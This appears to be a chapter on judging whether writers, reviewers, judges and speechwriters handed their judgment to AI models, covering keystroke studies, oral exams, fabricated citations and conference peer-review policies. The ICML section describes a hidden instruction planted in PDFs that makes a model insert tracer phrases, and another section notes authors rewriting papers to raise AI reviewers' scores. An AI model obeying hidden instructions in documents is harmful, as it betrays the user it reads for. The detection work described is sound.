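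Keystroke logs also record timing. Writing researchers conventionally treat pauses of more than about two seconds as a sign of planning, according to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026). In *IRIS*, Zhou, Chen and Chung (2026) describe a tool that uses such logs to infer when a writer is planning, writing or revising. They built it to help writers reflect on their own work, which is much easier than convincing a suspicious examiner. A paragraph that appears all at once was probably pasted, but it could have come from a chatbot or from the writer's own notes.

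Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, combined revision histories with chat logs. They had 24 students write a short essay on whether colleges should encourage students to follow their interests or to choose courses likely to lead to jobs. Eight wrote unaided, eight could send a chatbot up to three prompts, and eight could send as many as they liked. In each chatbot group, six of the eight students began writing before they asked for help. That suggests they supplied their own arguments, but the most common requests in both groups were for help developing arguments, so some of the later claims may have come from the model. Finding out where a claim originated requires tracing that particular claim, and this study's revision histories recorded only major changes, so they were too coarse to follow individual sentences.

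Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work. Of the eight with unlimited access, two said they would and six weren't sure. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten.

### Keystrokes from 869 editing sessions

The largest of these process studies looks at how people revise text written by a model. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed keystroke logs from an earlier experiment on abstracts of 45 computer science papers. The experiment paired each paper's original abstract with an AI-generated version that had matched content. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to revise one type or the other, and told only some of them whether a person or a model had written it. To earn a reward, participants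 had to get their version past at least two reviewers, who compared it with the original abstract.

The 869 logs contain 236,033 edits. Da Silva and colleagues grouped these into 3,941 bursts, starting a new burst whenever the editor paused for more than two seconds or jumped to another part of the text. They then sorted the bursts by what the editor did, such as replacing a phrase (substitution) or reworking material across one or more sentences (restructuring).

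Whether a person or a model had written an abstract hardly affected how much a burst of editing improved it. The source explained 0.4% of the variance in improvement, while the quality of the text before the burst explained 8.5%. But among participants with at least a master's degree, who produced 37% of the data, knowing the source changed the kind of editing they did.

| What the editor learned | Change in restructuring | Change in substitution |
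|---|---|---|
| A model wrote the abstract | −16.1 points | +18.8 points |
| A person wrote the abstract | +11.1 points | −17.7 points |

Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. When the more educated editors knew that a model had written the abstract, they mostly swapped phrases and left its structure alone. Even after editing, the AI abstracts had measurably clearer sentences, while the human ones were measurably more coherent as a whole. An author could therefore show a log of hundreds of edits without having reconsidered how a model had arranged the argument.

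The experiment can't show whether people delegate their judgment, because nobody in it had a position of their own to hand over. They were revising summaries of other people's research, and the reviewers rewarded them for keeping the content as it was. The timing data also don't show what editors did between bursts. The median pause before a burst was 34 seconds, about twice as long as the median burst, and an editor might have spent it weighing a claim or looking at a phone.

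Process records are most convincing when complete, but an examiner can seldom be sure that they are. The councillor could have asked the model for its opinion on her phone before she opened the document. She could also have retyped a model's text by hand, or had the model invent plausible early drafts. A full record that begins with her own argument is good evidence that she thought of it, but a missing record is weak evidence of anything, since most people have no reason to keep their drafts.

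### Quoting a text and understanding it

An examiner can also question the writer, and the choice of question matters a great deal.

| Task | Question for the councillor | What a good answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the wording | "Can you quote a sentence from your letter?" | She remembers the text |
| Explaining the argument | "Why do the bus times matter to your case?" | She knows how her claims support her position |
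| Answering an objection | "Would a weekly mobile library change your mind?" | She can weigh something that the letter doesn't mention |

Her ability to explain the argument and answer an objection is evidence of her judgment, while her ability to recall the wording mostly isn't. If a model translated her letter from Polish, she may be unable to quote any of it and still know exactly why she opposes the closure. Someone who memorized a generated letter could quote all of it.

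*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on this subject, mainly tested recall. The researchers divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use websites but no language models, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a topic from the SAT, a US university entrance test. An interviewer then asked them to quote a sentence from their essay without looking.

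| Session | No correct quotation, ChatGPT | No correct quotation, web search | No correct quotation, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 2 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| 3 | 6 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users struggled to quote anything from their essays. That difference is far too large to be chance. But most of it disappeared in the second session, when the same people, using the same tool, could quote what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues point out that by then participants knew the question was coming, which gave them a reason to remember their essays.

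The first session also shows why failing to quote is poor evidence of delegation. One ChatGPT user said the model had helped with checking grammar, "but everything else came from the brain". If that is true, this person used it only for editing but couldn't quote correctly either.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticize the experiment, which by their calculation needed about 159 participants. Sentences from ChatGPT may be more complex and so harder to remember, and the short time limit may have made people rely on the tool more than they normally would. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also contradicts itself about a fourth session, in which 18 participants switched between ChatGPT and no tools. Its results section reports that those who now wrote unaided were better at quoting, but its discussion reports the opposite. The brain recordings attracted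 most of the publicity, but the weaker connectivity in the ChatGPT group could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

Their most important criticism for the question of delegated judgment is that the interviewers also asked participants to summarize their main arguments, but Kosmyna and colleagues never report the results. Those answers would have been much better evidence than the quotations.

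### Oral examinations on submitted work

Universities have long used the viva voce, an oral examination on submitted work, to test students' understanding of their subject. It also lets examiners judge whether the work is original, but it takes so long that most universities reserve it for doctoral theses and borderline marks, according to *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025).

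*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes reviving the oral examination for a course on AI products at New York University. Students had been handing in thoughtful written analyses, but when the instructors questioned them in class, many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work. In the new final examination, a voice agent (a program that holds a spoken conversation) asked students about the goals, data and possible failures of their projects, and then about a case from the course. Three language models graded the transcripts. The examination averaged 22 minutes for the 36 students in autumn 2025 and 30 minutes for the 37 in spring 2026.

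About two-thirds of the students who answered a survey agreed that it had tested their actual understanding. But this was a field report without a control group, so it can't show how much more often students failed if a model had made their decisions for them. Some low scores had a different cause. In the autumn, students averaged 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, a topic the instructors realized they had barely taught. After they gave it more class time, the spring average was 2.70.

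*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an examination that graded students' understanding of their code but not its authorship. Students could use AI to write their programs, and the examiner asked why they had made particular choices and what the code would do if an input changed. One student submitted code that looked machine-generated and scored 92 for explaining it. Another couldn't explain a line of their script and scored 69. If the grade had also depended on authorship, the first student could have lost marks for how the code looked, and suspicion of misuse alone could have decided the second student's result.

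Researchers can also have trouble explaining their own work. In *greCAPTCHA* (2026), participants answered questions about their own papers and about papers they had never seen, and three scored worse on their own papers. *greCAPTCHA* says this probably reflects real gaps in understanding, but warns against punishing junior authors too harshly. Such gaps can arise without a language model, since a junior author may have run the experiments while a supervisor devised the argument. Busy officials could do just as badly on a speech that staff wrote for them.

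Nerves and difficulty with the language can also make people defend a text poorly even when they wrote it. In the New York course, 83% of the autumn respondents found the oral examination more stressful than a written one, as did 63% in the spring, after the instructors had fixed several faults in the voice agent. One international student said the hard part was sometimes putting thoughts into English under pressure, even when they knew the material. Practice may help, as *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites earlier research in which students' stress fell after their first oral examination.

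### Invented references and leftover phrases

Some errors show that nobody checked a particular item. Language models sometimes invent references, often with a plausible title and the names of real researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in several databases. Some titles could not be found even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase above that earlier level. They estimate that the four collections they examined gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

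Another 2026 study, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found far fewer fabricated references. It identified 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

The two studies agree that the problem is growing but are far apart on its size. In August 2025, Zhao and colleagues put the invented share at 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The articles they sampled there have about 51 references each:

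0.0027 × 51 ≈ 0.14

That is one invented reference for every seven papers, whereas the *Lancet* study found invented references in only one in 458 papers that year. The figures most likely differ because Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess of untraceable titles across the whole collection, while the *Lancet* study counted only references identified as fabricated.

An invented reference proves that the author never read that source and that nobody else looked it up in time. Editors and reviewers often don't check references. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints that had untraceable references with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

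An untraceable reference doesn't prove that the author delegated the argument. Most affected papers contain only a few among many real ones, as one would expect if authors wrote their own papers and had a model fill some gaps in the bibliography. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 references with invented details in 14 papers on computing education. One had the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors throughout. Whoever cited it may well have read the paper and used a model only to format the entry.

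If a nonexistent reference is the fifth in a list of background reading, the argument would survive without it. But if a paper's main claim rests on that reference, the author accepted the claim without seeing the evidence, and the model may have supplied both the claim and the source.

Leftover chatbot phrases can be more informative, because they sometimes reveal the request. "Here is a polished version of your paragraph" suggests editing, while "Here is a possible introduction for your topic" suggests generation. Either one shows that somebody pasted a reply and that nobody read that line carefully afterwards. But anyone who skims a generated paper will delete such a phrase, so we can infer little from its absence. The same is true of invented references. By the *Lancet* figure, about 0.4% of biomedical papers contain one, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model's wording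 in 89%.

### Errors in court filings

Courts have seen a steeper rise. A public database listed 712 decisions about AI-invented material by late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database, explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The total therefore depends on judges noticing the problem and writing about it. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. Many of them can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to check a citation.

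Fabricated support for an argument reveals little about who devised it, as individual cases show. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which a lawyer admitted having an AI tool revise a brief without checking its citations. The brief contained fabricated quotations and false accounts of what earlier cases had decided. The lawyer had asked only for a revision, which the chat-log studies would classify as editing. When the other side complained, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false accounts in place. Leaving them in is better evidence of poor judgment than the original failure to check, because by then the lawyer knew the brief needed checking.

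A prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a *Guardian* report that guestposter (2026) quotes in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. This can happen even if no model drafted the argument. Invented cases can also spread from person to person. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes two that first appeared in a Crown Prosecution Service document and then in a junior barrister's. Someone who copies such a citation has trusted a colleague and may never have used a model.

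### A study that could calibrate the evidence

Researchers need to test all these signs on people whose use of a model is known. They could pay several hundred people to read a folder of documents and write a two-page recommendation on a local issue, such as closing a library. They would randomly assign participants to write unaided, to write a full draft that a model then polishes, or to start from a model's recommendation and change it as they liked. A fourth group would start from a human assistant's recommendation, to show how people do when they delegate to a person.

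In the two groups that receive a draft recommendation, the researchers would choose at random whether each person's draft favoured or opposed closure. If 80% of people given a draft in favour recommended closure, and 30% of people given a draft against did, the draft would have decided the position of about half of them, provided nobody took the opposite position in reaction to it. This is the counterfactual test applied to a group. Each draft would also contain one claim that the folder contradicts and one invented reference. The researchers could then see whether people who miss the reference usually miss the false claim too. This would show how reliably an invented reference signals other unchecked errors in a text.

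Afterwards, everyone would explain their argument and answer an objection, with the text in front of them. To allow for nerves and weak English, participants could have a practice round and choose to speak or type in their preferred language. The graders wouldn't know who had used what. Participants would also answer questions about another person's recommendation on a similar issue, after the same amount of time to read it. With invented scores out of 100, the results for two of them might be:

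| Participant | Own text | Another person's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nervous speaker who devised her own argument | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| A confident speaker who kept the model's argument | 65 | 60 | 5 |

The raw score would make the confident speaker look like the real author, but the difference suggests the nervous speaker is. Some participants could also write in pairs and answer questions about each other's halves, to show how much an ordinary co-author knows.

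Half the participants would answer the questions immediately and without warning, and the other half after a week's notice. If, after a week, people who had kept the model's argument did as well as those who had devised their own, an oral examination could still be a fair basis for awarding a degree, since a university mainly wants to know what the student understands now. But such an examination would be almost useless for finding out whether an official had thought about a decision before signing it.

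## Peer reviews and other texts that carry a decision

Outsiders can check some decisions without a special test, because other people have judged the same case. The best example is peer review at ICLR, where usually three or four researchers each describe a submission's strengths and weaknesses and score it from 1 to 10. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, weighs the reviews in a metareview and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so anyone can compare an apparently AI-written review with human reviews of the same paper.

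Peer reviews are especially informative because they include a score. A reviewer who has a model polish her comments has no reason to change her score, but if she lets the model judge the paper, the score may well change. Court rulings and regulations also contain decisions, but a second person seldom decides the same case independently.

### The estimate for ICLR 2026

The company that makes Pangram estimated that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were AI-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that EditLens classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a control, the company ran EditLens on reviews from 2022, and it classified none as fully AI-generated. But reviewers in 2022 didn't have ChatGPT, so the control doesn't measure how often EditLens mistakes a review polished with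 AI for a generated one.

The benchmark by Saha and colleagues put that error rate at 3.1% for careful polishing, and the detection rate for generated reviews at 98.3%. Suppose that models generated 20% of the ICLR reviews and polished another 60%. Pangram would then flag:

0.20 × 0.983 + 0.60 × 0.031 ≈ 0.215

Polished reviews account for 1.9 of those 21.5 percentage points, less than a tenth of the flags, so careful polishing can't explain the estimate. But the benchmark's rates were much higher for reviews that a model had expanded from a person's points (92.6%) or polished under loose instructions (about 20%). The next table applies these rates to other invented mixtures.

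| Fully generated | Expanded from the reviewer's points | Polished | Reviews Pangram would label "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 60%, carefully | 21.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 60%, carefully | 21.0% |
| 0% | 20% | 60%, carefully | 20.4% |
| 9% | 0% | 60%, loosely | 20.8% |

All four mixtures roughly reproduce the published figure, so the count of flagged reviews can't show whether the share of reviewers who contributed no assessment of their own is a fifth or close to zero.

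### What the scores show

Emi found that reviews with more AI-written text gave higher scores on average. Emi argues that the averages would have been equal if reviewers had used AI only to reword their own opinions, so reviewers must be outsourcing their judgment. Comparing scores is the right kind of test, but the averages cover different papers, and reviewers may have used AI more often on the better ones.

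Abdulhai and colleagues avoided that problem. They selected about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that each had one fully human review and one that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated. Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, a difference of only 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point.

An earlier study of ICLR 2024 found a smaller gap and tested whether it affected decisions. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used GPTZero to estimate that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI assistance. Scores in these reviews were 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers. The researchers then paired similar papers whose other scores were identical. For example, they could pair a paper that had human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted third review with one that had the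 same two scores and a human third review. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

Whether gaps of this size indicate delegation depends on how a model would score the papers by itself. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, measured both. In reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.244 points higher than other reviewers of the same papers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.340 points higher. When GPT-4o wrote entire reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, the gaps were 1.623 and 2.248 points. If a share d of the AI-assisted reviewers had submitted such a model's score and the others had scored like unaided reviewers, then:

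d = 0.244 / 1.623 ≈ 0.15 for human-written papers

d = 0.340 / 2.248 ≈ 0.15 for AI-assisted papers

This is a rough figure. The averages would be the same if every reviewer had moved their own score 15% of the way towards the model's. Some reviewers may also have asked for a harsh review or used a stricter model, in which case more reviewers could have delegated the score.

The scores at ICLR 2026 give a similar result. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Agents using a GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and those using Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. A model's own verdict would therefore be 1.8 to 3 points higher than a human's, whereas the scores in the reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues examined were 0.3 points higher than those in human reviews. Even when a model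 apparently wrote the whole review, the score was usually much closer to a human's than to the one these agents would have given.

### What the reasons show

AI reviews seem to resemble human reviews less in their reasons than in their scores. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o list the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned. Human reviews were 58% more likely than AI reviews to list clarity as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. Emi found that AI reviews are longer, which could explain some of the extra comments but not why they list clarity as a weakness less often.

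Baumann and colleagues found that their AI agents often asked different authors the same questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while even the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

Together, the scores and reasons suggest that many reviewers choose the score themselves and let a model supply much of the justification, like the councillor who already opposes the closure and asks a model for arguments. These reviewers are still delegating something substantial, because authors revise their papers in response to the reasons, and area chairs weigh those reasons when reviewers disagree.

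When a reviewer adopts a model's score, whether a paper is accepted can depend on which model the reviewer uses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared three models' scores on 50 ICLR papers with the average human score. The correlation was 0.62 for one model and −0.01 for another. Authors can also exploit a reviewer who relies on a model. Baumann and colleagues gave a model each paper and its AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without new research. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points.

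### Area chairs

Metareviews are a more serious case, since they recommend whether a conference should accept a paper. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI involvement in up to 49% of metareviews at ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the metareview showed such signs.

The researchers tested whether the chairs were following a model's advice by giving GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and having it decide which to accept. It accepted 44, and the chairs had accepted 107. Its decisions also matched the chairs' less often when their metareviews showed signs of AI (68.9% of the time) than when they didn't (76.9%). If chairs had been handing their decisions to a model like GPT-4o, the AI-assisted metareviews would probably be harsher than the others and match its decisions more often. Most chairs much more likely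 made the decision themselves and had a model help write it up, although a different model or prompt might have accepted more papers.

### Separating the model's effect from the reviewer's

Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, even when they review the same paper. For example, people who review outside their specialty might be both reluctant to give low scores and more likely to use a model. Their reviews would then be more generous even if the model only corrected their grammar. The studies by Russo Latona, Sharma, Abdulhai and their colleagues can't rule this out, because reviewers decided for themselves whether to use AI.

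Random assignment solves the problem. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tried it in 2026 with two policies. Policy A barred reviewers from using language models, and Policy B let them use the models to understand papers and polish reviews. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, about half were content with either policy.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports the outcome. The average scores under the two policies were 3.31 and 3.32, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under Policy A said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% under Policy B. Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use gives a rough estimate of how much using a model changed a reviewer's score:

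0.01 / (0.915 − 0.225) ≈ 0.014 points

This result is practically zero, which suggests that much of the gap in the earlier studies came from differences between reviewers. It also fits how reviewers said they used AI, most commonly to polish their own text (73.8%) and to understand the paper (66.5%).

However, the experiment mostly tested permission to use AI for help, because Policy B also forbade reviewers to delegate their judgment. Even so, 36.5% of reviewers under Policy B admitted at least one forbidden use, whether delegating their judgment or breaking another rule. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) concludes that a policy's label doesn't show how people actually evaluate papers.

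The average score can also stay about the same while individual scores rise and fall. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. A reviewer who adopted such scores would raise the scores of weak papers and lower those of strong ones, and the average might hardly change at a conference with enough strong papers. Comparing the spread of scores under the two policies would detect this better than comparing averages.

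NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, designed a more revealing experiment for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work alone, chat freely with a model, or chat with more structured guidance. It logs the conversations, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in. Researchers could then compare the same person's reviews with and without a model. Recording a provisional score before each reviewer opens the chat would help show how much the conversation changed the verdict. The main weakness is that only volunteers take part, and they may be less willing to ask the model for a verdict because they know researchers will read their prompts.

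### Drawing the line

Conferences have set different rules for using language models to polish a review and to judge a paper. In 2025, NeurIPS banned them from the core tasks of reviewing, while EMNLP, a conference on language technology, allowed them for paraphrasing, grammar checks and proofreading, but not for a review's content. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use and held them responsible for whatever the model wrote.

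ICML went into the most detail. Its Policy B forbids "delegation of judgement and critique", which includes asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for key points or an outline, or for questions for the authors. It recommends that reviewers read the paper, during which they may ask a model to explain the mathematics. They then write down the strengths, the weaknesses and their overall judgment outside the chat before having the model polish the text.

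If a reviewer forms her own position before a model rewords it, she can more easily notice if the model changes anything. But the finished review looks the same if she consults the model first. Reviewers who broke the ICML rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. In some cases, permitted and forbidden uses are indeed hard to separate. A reviewer may ask a model how a paper relates to earlier work, and the answer could easily include the criticism that the main idea isn't new.

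### Enforcing the rules

ICLR chose to judge reviews by their quality rather than by how they were written. According to its retrospective on the 2026 conference, the organizers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs considered this along with other signs of a poor review, and the organizers will remove reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality. The organizers didn't want to punish reviewers who used a model for the writing but made sound judgments. This approach protects people whose reviews a detector has misclassified, but it also lets through a reviewer who delegated everything to a model that happened to produce a sensible review.

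ICML looked for direct evidence that reviewers had broken a promise. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. A person reading the paper wouldn't see it, but a model would, and it told the model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases. The number of possible pairs is:

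170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14 billion

A reviewer would almost never use both phrases by accident, and a person also checked every match. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews.

ICML caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that contained phrases used to detect model use. They came from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, because it requires some authors to review in return for having their own work considered. For 51 of the reviewers, more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

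ICML caught 1% of reviews, while 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted using a model. This gap isn't surprising, because the trap works only if someone uploads the PDF and leaves both phrases in the text. It misses anyone who asks a model to polish a draft, or who asks it about the paper and then writes the review unaided.

A hidden phrase is therefore better evidence of delegation than an AI-like style. It isn't proof, because a reviewer could upload the paper along with her own draft and ask for better English. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

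AAAI, a general AI conference, took the most open approach. For its 2026 conference, it commissioned an AI review of each paper and provided it alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and chairs preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. A chair who knows that a review comes from a model can decide how much weight to give it, whereas a chair at ICLR who reads an undisclosed AI review may count it as another expert's opinion.

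### Court rulings

Court rulings usually have no second verdict to compare them with, but mistakes sometimes reveal how a judge's office produced one. In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that the court had issued the draft before the usual checks.

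The corrected order still blocked the law, so the decision probably didn't depend on the model. Some of the published reasons did, as seems true of many of the ICLR reviews. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion the same month after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations in it. He told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission.

The two opinions in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 insurance case, show what ChatGPT contributed and that human judgment prevailed. The case raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the appeal judges, asked ChatGPT, which said it could, and he published the exchange in a separate opinion. The court nevertheless ruled against the landscaper, because he had stated in his insurance application that he didn't install recreational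 equipment.

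## Ghostwriters, speechwriters and law clerks

Judges and presidents had other people write for them long before ChatGPT. In these cases the drafter is usually a known person, rival drafts sometimes survive, and a vote or a policy shows what the signer decided. Researchers can therefore use them to study whether the signer, whom Goffman calls the principal, still controls the position when someone else chooses the wording.

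### From commission to speech

The White House hired its first speechwriter in the 1920s. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) describes how speechwriters later became less involved in policy. John F. Kennedy's speechwriter Ted Sorensen was also one of his top advisers. But Richard Nixon set up a separate writing office in 1969, and later speechwriters often knew little about the debates behind the policies they described.

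Robinson (2007) describes in *Tear Down This Wall* how he wrote Ronald Reagan's June 1987 speech at the Berlin Wall. In April his superiors told him only that Reagan would speak at the wall to about 10,000 people and should probably discuss foreign policy. The senior American diplomat in Berlin told him what to leave out, including anything inflammatory about the wall. At dinner that evening his hostess, Ingeborg Elz, said that if the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was serious about reform, he could prove it by getting rid of the wall. Robinson built the speech around her remark.

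The draft went to Reagan on 15 May, four weeks before he was due to give it. At a meeting three days later he said he liked it. When Robinson asked what he wanted to tell people on the other side of the wall, he picked out the passage about tearing it down. The State Department and the National Security Council then tried to remove that passage, submitting at least seven rival drafts without it. The National Archives' *Presidential Address* (1987) is a copy of the speech from 29 May with the council's comments and edits. George Shultz, the secretary of state, objected twice. On 5 June an aide explained the objections to Reagan and had him reread the passage, and Reagan decided to keep it.

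Robinson has an interest in the story and published this account twenty years later, though he quotes several colleagues who were there. If he is right, most other drafters would have left the line out, so by the counterfactual test the president's position depended on who wrote the speech. But Reagan clearly passed the control test. He knew which sentence was in dispute, his own officials had argued against it, and he had alternatives ready. He had also criticized the Soviet system for decades, which is why Robinson expected him to like the idea.

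The rival drafts also show how changing the wording can change the position. The diplomat's version contained the line "One day, this ugly wall will disappear." Both versions condemn the wall, but the diplomat's leaves out the demand for action. An official could still have presented the substitution as a matter of tone.

A drafter can also supply a whole policy. Harry Truman's inaugural address of January 1949 set out four foreign policy aims. According to Milestone Documents' *Harry S. Truman*, the first three were well established, but the fourth, technical help for poorer countries, was new. Benjamin Hardy, a press officer in the State Department, had developed the idea and argued strongly for putting it in the speech. "Point Four" took the country by surprise, according to the Truman Library's *The Challenge of International Aid*. Congress approved the programme in 1950 and authorized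 $35 million for it.

A tribute in the Congressional Record (1999) also credits Hardy with the idea. Tributes tend to be generous, but the Truman Library's *Benjamin H. Hardy Papers* include drafts he wrote for the address. Without Hardy, Truman would probably have given a three-point speech. Yet other people could still turn down Hardy's proposal, since he had to persuade them to include the fourth point and Congress had to vote for the money.

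### What speechwriters say about control

The ethical debate about speechwriting has mostly been about whether speakers get undeserved credit, rather than whether they delegate their judgment. In a 1961 article, the communication scholar Ernest Bormann argued that ghostwriting deceives the audience, because the speech doesn't represent the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement". Defenders reply that audiences know about speechwriters, that leaders are busy, and that hiring a writer is like hiring an accountant. A minister may be much less eloquent than her speech suggests and still hold every view in it.

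Świątczak-Wasilewska put Bormann's charge to 20 speechwriters, most of them working for governments, and most rejected it. A writer for a Swedish prime minister said he knew what his employer wanted to say after "hours and hours of dialogue". A writer for a Dutch prime minister said he had often written speeches he disagreed with, since a speech reflects the speaker's opinions and not the writer's. The respondents were defending their own trade and were reached through professional conferences, so the survey can't show how often speakers actually supply the position. The exceptions they made are more informative. They saw an ethical problem when writer and speaker hardly work together, and when lobbyists or sponsors write the speech.

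Speakers don't always have a position to pass on. For *Ghosting Authenticity*, Bruss (2011) interviewed Alan Perlman, who had been at General Motors for only a few weeks when he had to write a speech for its chairman, Roger Smith. Perlman asked a vice president what Smith should say, and the vice president told him to write a first draft. Perlman concluded that he would have to be Smith's "alter-intellect". He recalled that some of the executives he wrote for had ideas of their own, and that for others he "had to fill in the pieces". Smith could have rejected anything in the draft, but Perlman had chosen the ideas Smith would react to.

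### Law clerks and the wording of opinions

Each US Supreme Court justice employs about four law clerks, usually recent graduates who stay for a year. Clerks research cases, discuss them with the justice and often draft the opinion that explains the decision. One former clerk estimated that clerks produce "well over half" of the text the court publishes. The justices normally settle the outcome before anyone starts drafting.

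*Ghostwriters on the court?* (Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman, 2002) looked for clerks' personal styles in the first drafts that two justices circulated in the 1985 term. Lewis Powell worked on each opinion with several clerks, while Thurgood Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to his clerks. The clerks' styles showed up in both justices' drafts but were clearer in Marshall's. The evidence is limited to two justices and one term, but it suggests that a drafter's style can become harder to detect when several people work on a text.

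Most justices' drafts are not public. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, therefore worked from finished opinions, on the theory that a justice who relies on a changing group of clerks will have a less consistent style. They counted 63 function words, such as "the", "also" and "her", which writers use at much the same rate whatever the subject. For each word in each opinion, they compared the actual count *c* with the count *e* they would expect if the justice always used the word at the same rate:

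V = [Σ (*c* − *e*)² / *e*] / [63(*K* − 1)]

*K* is the number of opinions. The sum covers all of them, with one extra category for all other words. *V* is about 1 if the counts differ only by chance, and higher if the style varies.

The score rose from 2.59 under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s to 3.59 under Chief Justice Roberts. As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon calculated the score for two appeals court judges known for writing their own opinions, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook. Both scored lower than any justice then on the Supreme Court. Rosenthal and Yoon conclude that justices increasingly rely on clerks to write for them.

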